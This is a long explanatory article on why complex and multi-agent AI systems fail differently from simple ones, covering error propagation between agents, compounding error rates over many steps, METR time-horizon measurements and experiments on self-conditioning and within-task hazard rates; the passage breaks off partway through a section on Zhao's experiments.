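# How failures of complex AI systems differ from those of simpler ones: compounding errors, propagation between agents and hard-to-find causes

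## Simple and complex AI systems, and what a different kind of failure would be

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and the simplest way to use one is to ask it a question and read the answer. Many AI systems now let a model take many steps in a row, such as searching the web, running code, keeping notes and handing work to other models, before any person sees a result. Researchers often hold that such systems fail differently. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a paper on tracing failures to their origin, states that an error in a single-agent pipeline typically comes from one localized misprediction, whereas in a system of several agents a subtle mistake by one component can spread through later steps and derail the joint plan. The paper gives this as background in its introduction and does not measure it. Whether the contrast holds depends on what counts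 as a different kind of failure, so some terms need to be defined first.

### One answer, one agent, many agents

A model that answers one question works in a single pass. It receives the question and generates an answer, and nothing in the answer comes back to it. An **agent** is a language model run in a loop, with tools and memory, to carry out a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning how to make progress, acting on the environment through tools, and observing the outcome. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Each pass through the loop adds at least one **step**, meaning an action or inference by a model whose result later actions may use. The agent keeps these results in memory, so a wrong result at step four is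 still there at step five.

A **multi-agent system** consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share an environment while working. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define an agent system by its set of agents, the environment they share, a communication topology and a policy for orchestrating the work. A system with only one agent is a single-agent system, however many tools the agent uses and however often it rereads its own output. The **topology** specifies which agents receive which other agents' output. Independent agents work separately, and the system only pools their results. Decentralized agents exchange messages as peers. In a centralized system, all communication passes through an **orchestrator**, an agent that divides a task among worker agents and combines their results. Hybrid systems add direct messages between the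 workers. All of these multi-agent arrangements lose some information, because the agents must compress what they have found into messages, whereas a single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one memory.

Suppose a client asks a system that writes market reports for one on European heat pumps. A planner splits the request into questions, a searcher finds web pages and extracts figures from them, an analyst computes growth rates and forecasts, and a writer drafts the text. A reviewer checks the draft and either returns it to the writer or releases it. In the simplest topology, the work runs in a line from planner to reviewer, with one loop between writer and reviewer. A designer could instead make the planner an orchestrator and route every result through it. Either way, the system can store a **trace**, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. An engineer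 would read this first after a bad report.

This report-writing system is invented, but similar systems are in use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and creates subagents to search in parallel. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. However, Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding. Several customer-facing systems did pass work through a series of stages, but often only one agent was active at a time and the original context was passed on in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Much of what companies deploy is therefore more complex than a system that gives a single answer, but simpler than the five-agent report writer.

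### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for the failure of systems built from parts long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions from dependable computing, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system. A **failure** is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, such as when it delivers a wrong result. An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong internal message. A **fault** is the judged or supposed cause of an error, such as a defect or a bad input. If a web page prints the 2019 sales of heat pumps under the heading "2024", the page is a fault, and the searcher's note giving that number as the 2024 figure is an error. The system fails when the client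 receives a report with the number in it.

Many errors never get that far. The analyst may not use the figure, the searcher may replace it with one from a better source, or the reviewer may strike it out. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on whether the system ever needs the part of its state that is wrong. Counting the errors in a trace can therefore overstate how badly a system performs. It is also easy to overestimate performance, because failures can go unnoticed. In the tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the run finished normally and produced a plausible but useless response.

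The definitions apply at every level, since each component is itself a system. When the searcher delivers a wrong figure, it has failed, but the report-writing system so far contains only an error. For the analyst, which receives the figure, the searcher's failure is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault leads to an error, the error leads to a failure, and one component's failure leads to a fault in the next. They also note that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

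### Calculating the failure rate of the whole from the parts

Reliability engineers commonly estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, describes the usual models. In a **series** arrangement, the system fails as soon as any component fails. If the components fail independently, the chance that the system works is the product of the chances that each component works. Suppose that the five agents fail independently, that each does its job correctly in 95% of runs, and that none ever repairs another's mistake. The chance of a correct report is then 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so about 23% of reports fail even though each agent fails in only 5% of runs.

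A **redundant** system can survive the loss of some components. Suppose three searchers look up the same figure, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The system keeps the answer on which at least two agree. Exactly two searchers are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.001. Counting both cases as failures gives a failure rate of 2.8%, against 10% for one searcher. Three pumps in a cellar, each failing 10% of the time, would do better, since one working pump is enough and all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. The searchers need a majority because nothing marks which figure from the web is right.

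Both calculations assume that each component has a fixed failure rate that an engineer can measure beforehand. This suggests a test for whether a complex system fails differently from a simple one: could an engineer compute the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components, each measured in isolation? The engineer may use the wiring diagram, including the rule for counting votes, but no measurements of the components working together. If so, the complex system may fail more or less often than a simple one, but testing the components is enough to predict how often. If not, even perfect tests of the components give the wrong failure rate for the system.

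A failure rate always depends on the mix of inputs, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, so a rate measured in isolation may not hold inside the system. For example, an analyst tested on clean tables may fail at quite a different rate when it works on whatever the searcher sends.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, came close to running this test on a working system. They had three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list each substance's hazard codes, with a majority vote on each code. Each model read the page for each of nine substances ten times. On substances with two or more codes, the models working alone failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. From these separate records, and assuming the models failed independently, the team calculated that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2%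 of requests. They estimated 1.2% to 5.0% from the voted results themselves. The ranges overlap, though the calculated one is somewhat higher.

This gives modest support to reasoning from the parts to the whole system. There were only nine substances, and both ranges come from the same runs, so their agreement is a check on consistency, not a prediction of new cases. The one time the vote failed is perhaps more instructive. A server error had lost one model's answer, so the fallback rule required the other two models to agree, but one of them had left out a code. The calculation did not include the fallback rule. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that engineers should test and model the rule for combining answers like any other component.

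### Three grades of difference

A complex system can differ from a simple one by exposure, by dependence or by interaction.

**Exposure** means that the same errors have more chances to occur. A model that answers one question about heat-pump sales may misread its source. A searcher that collects forty figures for a report has the same small chance of misreading a source with each one. The report is therefore more likely than the single answer to contain a mistake, and the multiplication used for a series arrangement gives the size of the difference. Exposure is enough to explain the warning in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* that every additional agent is "another potential point of failure". Failures by exposure pass the test, because the engineer needs only the error rates of the parts.

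**Dependence** means that a component's error rate changes with its context or its connections. Suppose the searcher gets the market size wrong in 5% of reports, and the reviewer, tested alone on drafts with planted mistakes, catches 90% of them. An engineer would expect from these two rates that 0.5% of reports would go out with the wrong market size. But in the running system, the reviewer checks the figure with much the same web search that the searcher used and lands on the same bad page, so it catches only 20% of these mistakes. As a result, 4% of reports go out wrong, eight times the calculated share, even though both original measurements were accurate.

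The calculation left out the rate at which the reviewer misses the searcher's mistakes. An engineer who measures that rate can correct the calculation, but only by running the two agents together, which the test doesn't allow. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that adding copies of the final agent can't mask an error that every copy receives from the same earlier stage. Agents can also depend on each other through instructions. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent of its research system could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved, though it published no measurements of the effect. A failure rate measured for a subagent before such a change may no longer apply after it.

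Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google had described the same thing in 2015, in systems built from much simpler models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. A model that predicts from many input signals learns to use each one in combination with the others, so a shift in one signal can change how it uses all the rest. Whole models become entangled in a similar way, and Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models.

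For example, suppose three models answer the same hundred questions and decide by majority vote. Each gets ten questions wrong, but no two models miss the same question, so the vote is always right. Engineers then improve the first model until it misses only six, all of which the second model also misses. The first model is now more accurate, but the vote is wrong on six questions. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience with live systems and reported no failure rates. Some of what they describe depends on retraining models on new data, which agents need not do during a task, but the point about coinciding errors applies equally to agents.

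**Interaction** means that the system fails even though no component does. Suppose the reviewer is instructed to flag every claim that lacks two sources, and the writer is instructed to delete whatever the reviewer flags. The client's main question was how large the market will be in 2030, and only one body has published a forecast. The searcher finds it, the analyst uses it properly, the reviewer flags it and the writer deletes it. The client receives a tidy, accurate report that does not answer the question. Each agent followed its instructions, and testing each one against them would have found a failure rate of zero, so the engineer has no component failures to put into the calculation. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, there is still a fault, but it lies in the system's specification, because of how two reasonable instructions combine.

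*Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing failed runs, describes the general form of this pattern, in which several agents may complete their assigned work but their combined outputs leave part of the request unresolved. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the system. Charles Perrow's theory of industrial accidents covers a related case, in which several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Reid and colleagues make the strongest claim, that failures in multi-agent systems "do not decompose across individual agents". However, they add that many, though not all, of the failures they catalogue propagate or amplify the failures of single agents, and those cases belong under dependence.

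The distinction between dependence and interaction also varies with what counts as a component. An engineer who treated the writer and the reviewer as one component could test the pair, count how often it deletes an answer that the client needs, and enter that rate in the calculation like any other. The deleted forecast is a failure by interaction only if each agent is a separate component. That division is natural because developers usually test and replace agents individually, but a claim that a failure "belongs to no component" means little unless its author specifies the components.

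## How small error rates multiply over many steps

An agent that works on a task for hours may take hundreds of steps, so a small error rate per step can produce a high failure rate for the whole task. In the simplest model, steps succeed or fail independently, and a single error makes the task fail. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ.

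Suppose the searcher in the report-writing system needs twenty steps to establish the size of the heat-pump market and gets each one right 95% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An engineer who checked single steps would probably call the searcher reliable, but almost two runs in three would end with a wrong market size.

The formula also shows how many steps a task can have if the agent must succeed with probability s. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p).

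| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so the 50% length is roughly 0.69/e. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes this length about ten times greater. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the task by a factor that does not depend on p. The 80% length is always about a third of the 50% length, and the 99% length is about a seventieth of it.

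### LeCun's argument and the opposite conclusion

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to autoregressive language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If any one token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

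The same equation supports an optimistic argument. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. Progress on short questions may therefore seem to level off while the tasks that agents can finish become much longer. This argument assumes that e falls while the required success rate stays fixed, whereas LeCun held e fixed as n grew. Researchers can only find out whether e falls, and how fast, by measuring it.

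What counts as leaving the set of correct answers is also ambiguous. If any false statement along the way counts, a model can return to the set by noticing the mistake and correcting it, so (1 − e)ⁿ is too pessimistic. If an answer leaves the set only when no correct ending is possible any more, the model cannot return by definition, but few tokens have that effect, and e may be far smaller than the rate at which a reader would spot slips. The two rates can differ widely, since some models write out long reasoning with false starts and corrections before giving a right answer.

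### Errors that the agent repairs

A model in which the agent is either on track or off track shows how much the assumption of no recovery matters. An agent that is on track goes off track at the next step with probability 0.05, as before. An agent that is off track now returns to being on track at the next step with probability 0.5. If x is the probability of being on track at one step, the probability at the next is 0.95x + 0.5(1 − x).

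If an agent has a 5% chance of going off track at each step and a 50% chance of returning once it is off, an agent that starts on track is on track with probability 95% after one step, 92.8% after two and 91.7% after three. The probability then settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, because by then the agent returns to the track as often as it leaves it. It is about 91% at both step 20 and step 200, whereas without recovery it would already have fallen to 36% by step 20.

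The agent still has only a 36% chance of making no error in twenty steps, so recovery helps only if it undoes an error's consequences. Whether it does depends on what the task requires. A coding agent can break some code at step six and fix it at step eight, and only the final code matters. But if a search agent copies a wrong figure at step six and then only resumes working correctly at step eight, the wrong figure is still in its notes.

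Most agents probably fall between the two models. If the searcher repairs nine errors in ten, its 5% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.5% rate. A twenty-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, and the 50% length rises from 14 steps to 138. Repairs by another component, through checking or voting, would have the same effect. The formula pⁿ still holds if p is the chance that a step leaves no lasting error, which an engineer cannot learn by testing single steps.

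### Compounding when a learner copies an expert

All these calculations also use the same error rate for every situation. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, gives a reason to doubt this. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

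The bound holds because the first error can come at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each, and after it the learner may get every remaining step wrong. With 100 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, the learner would get 0.1 steps wrong on average if an error spoiled only its own step, but about 5 if every step after the first error were also wrong.

The first error makes later ones more likely because it puts the program in an unfamiliar situation. For example, an expert driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so recordings of the driver contain few examples of steering back from the verge. A program trained on them drifts slightly, reaches a position that was rare in the recordings, and steers worse than before. Its measured error rate was accurate only for the middle of the lane.

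*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which reduces the problem by changing the training data. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the data include the learner's own mistakes and ways to recover from them. The extra error then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited extra error. DAgger cannot stop an irreparable mistake from ruining all the remaining steps. In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it was shown, but after fifteen rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell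 off.

Later work found that plain copying is sometimes better than Ross and Bagnell's bound implies, and sometimes much worse. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied learners trained with log loss, a penalty that grows as the learner gives less probability to the expert's action. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In that case, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with T, as long as the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policies are not harder to learn for longer tasks. Roughly, when one policy governs every step, a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same skill, so ε falls as T rises.

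Language models learn to predict text with log loss, so this result weakens the claim that errors must compound quadratically in models trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train agents, weakens it further because the model learns from its own runs.

Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie reached a much bleaker result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). A robot's actions are quantities such as forces and angles, which a learner can get slightly wrong at every step. Even if the physical system damps small disturbances and the expert acts smoothly, a simple, smooth copy of the expert can make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T. More complex policies can avoid this, as can learners whose expert data are varied enough. A language model chooses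 tokens from a finite list, so the result does not carry over directly to agents that work in text. Still, the same small ε can lead to no penalty for length, a quadratic one or an exponential one, and an engineer could not determine which by measuring ε more precisely on the expert's data.

### Measuring length in human working time

To test this on real agents, researchers have to decide what counts as a step, and there is no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the **time horizon**, which is how long skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

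METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

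METR also requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The searcher's forty unrelated figures are not a long task in this sense, so a time horizon does not directly give the chance of getting them all right, though the multiplication rule applies to them too.

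### Ord's constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected METR's measurements to the multiplication rule. He assumed that the **hazard rate**, here the chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work given no failure so far, stays constant throughout a task. Under this assumption, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in pⁿ, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

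Ord drew exponential curves through the results of six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, with one free parameter instead of two. He described the evidence as suggestive and called for a formal comparison. If the hazard rate is constant, as an exponential curve implies, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For OpenAI's later GPT-5, they were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). That ratio is 0.18, one of several signs that the hazard rate is not really constant.

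Ord took the good fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference seems weak. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors throughout a task also has a constant hazard rate, only a lower one, so we cannot tell from the shape of the curve how often agents recover. Ord found a better clue in the results for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, where a constant hazard rate would have made their success rate much lower. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

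On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at each step, tasks of similar length would all show mixed results. Many long tasks seem to contain a step that the agent cannot do at all. Average success can still fall exponentially, because a longer task is more likely to contain such a step, but the per-step success rate p is then partly the share of steps within the agent's ability. Running the agent again will not get it past the steps it cannot do.

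### Whether compounding sets a ceiling

Compounding errors would put a fixed ceiling on the length of tasks only if developers could not reduce the error rate, and measurements show that rate falling quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

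Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On Ord's model, the hazard rate has therefore fallen from about 1.2% per minute of human time to about 0.04% in twenty months, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Ord notes that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task lengthens the horizon by the same factor at every level of reliability, whatever the shape of the curve. He took the similar doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons as a sign that the hazard rate was falling in this way.

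The speed of the trend is better established than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from long tasks, because few people have been timed on them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the November tasks are also estimates.

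Some doublings in task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent gains are all in the harder range, which makes a ceiling look even less likely.

As LeCun's formula predicts, each model succeeds less often on longer tasks, but the formula does not determine how long a task models can manage, and that length has grown a great deal. It is much shorter for anyone who needs high reliability. On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete tasks of about 23 minutes with 99% reliability, and tasks of little more than two minutes with 99.9%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of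 them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

Horizons are also shorter on work that nobody designed as a test. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of under twenty minutes on real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

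Compounding may not explain the whole gap, because real assignments are often vague and some require judgment that models lack even on short tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that cannot tell a useful evaluation from a useless one would fail at this task even if it made no mistakes along the way.

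## Whether errors become more likely as a task goes on

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong at the hundredth step as at the first. If that is true, an engineer can measure the error rate on short tasks and calculate how often the agent will complete long ones. The calculation will overestimate the completion rate if errors become more likely during a task, and underestimate it if they become less likely. Experiments that check every step of an artificial task have mostly found that the error rate rises. Analyses of METR's time-horizon data, which record only whether an agent completed each task, at first seemed to show that it falls.

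### Models that repeat their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Qwen3-32B performed best, but it still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would get through 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time.

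A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. The share of correct turns still fell as the task went on.

This could have happened because the text in front of the model grew longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. But accuracy at turn 100 was lower still when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and length cannot explain that difference because it was the same in every case. The team uses the term **self-conditioning** for a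 model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context.

A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list full of wrong answers probably continues with another wrong answer. Looking up the next word is as easy after a wrong total as after a right one, so the model doesn't face unfamiliar situations as the imitation learner does when it drifts towards the verge.

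Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, still showed self-conditioning. They were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors in the history grew.

Training models to reason before answering stopped earlier errors from making later ones more likely. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained this way were about as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a right answer instead of a probable continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. When ordinary models were only prompted to write out their working, their accuracy still fell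 as the share of errors in their history rose. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking soon filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues present the effect as an observation about current models that further training might change. They also looked for it in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. This is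 much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, since an agent may also repeat itself because it cannot do the task.

The harm from self-conditioning depends on whether the task can tolerate an error. Suppose the searcher in the report-writing system collects forty figures, getting each one wrong 2% of the time until its first mistake and 20% of the time afterwards. The chance that all forty are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, the same as without self-conditioning, which only begins after the first mistake. But the average number of wrong figures per report rises from 0.8 to 3.0. An engineer who tested the searcher on single figures would correctly predict how many reports are flawless but badly underestimate how many errors the others contain.

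By the same reasoning, ordinary mistakes and the growing context, not self-conditioning, must explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely completed 15 turns without a mistake. Self-conditioning does harm in tasks where the agent could otherwise continue after a mistake or correct it.

### Why the hazard rate seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, to METR's results. On this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ). The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, as Ord had assumed in 2025, but rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. With a κ of 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the length of work done so far doubles.

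Hamilton's estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for models, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as a special case of it with one. He also noted that κ had changed little over the years and that models had improved almost entirely through the scale s.

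The shape matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a κ of 0.6 instead of 1 cuts the 99% horizon from about 23 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR's own S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

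The hazard rate could plausibly fall within each task, since an agent that has survived the first hour may have found an approach that works. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. The curve pools tasks of different difficulty, and pooling alone can make the rate appear to fall when it is constant within each task.

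Suppose an agent starts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, with a constant failure rate of 1% per step on the easy tasks and 20% per step on the hard ones.

| Step | Easy tasks still on track | Hard tasks still on track | Failure rate at this step, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 951 | 328 | 5.9% |
| 11 | 904 | 107 | 3.0% |
| 21 | 818 | 12 | 1.3% |

At step 1, the pooled rate is the average of 1% and 20%. By step 11, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy and the pooled rate is 3.0%. An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

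Demographers have long known this effect from mortality statistics, where the frailest people die first, and Ord mentioned it in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that if tasks differ in difficulty in the way survival analysts usually assume, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 implies only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. The same holds for METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's published horizons have a ratio of 0.18, which is evidence against a single constant rate for all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

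### What running each task twice adds

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks shows how much its chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose it completes half of all one-hour tasks. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent instead always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

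Zhao uses this agreement between runs to find the shape of the hazard rate. If the rate is constant, two runs of a ten-step task carry as much total risk as one run of a twenty-step task of the same difficulty, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent completes ten-step tasks 51% of the time. Two runs of the same ten-step task both succeed 41% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run of a twenty-step task. The match shows that the hazard rate is constant, even though the pooled rate falls steeply.

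If the hazard rate rose within each task, an agent that had completed the first ten steps of a twenty-step task would be more likely to fail in the last ten than it had been in the first ten. A single twenty-step run would then be less likely to succeed than two ten-step runs would be to both succeed. In general, if failures within tasks follow a Weibull distribution with shape k, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. When k is 2, that length is only about 1.4 times t.

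The method assumes that the first ten steps of a twenty-step task are as hard as a ten-step task (the **prefix assumption**). If longer tasks are harder from the start, the agent will do worse on them than the pairs of short runs predict, and an analyst will wrongly conclude that the hazard rate is rising. Zhao proves that records of success and failure at the end of tasks generally cannot reveal this mistake, because whenever the chance of success simply declines with length, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the records equally well. Researchers need to know whether a run was still correct at a fixed point partway through, on tasks whose beginnings match.

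### Four experiments on the same steps in shorter and longer tasks

Zhao therefore built tasks whose beginnings do match. The model starts from a given number and repeatedly multiplies it by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another, reporting the result of each step. A 24-step task is identical to the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao ran four experiments, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Each experiment used 100 such problems, with eight runs at each length. Three experiments tested Qwen3-8B and one tested gpt-oss-20b, both open models with reasoning switched on.

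The prefix assumption failed every time. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. That gap was 15.5 percentage points, and in later experiments on the same model it was between 9.5 and 14 points. Tasks of 24 steps were too easy for gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in the longer task.

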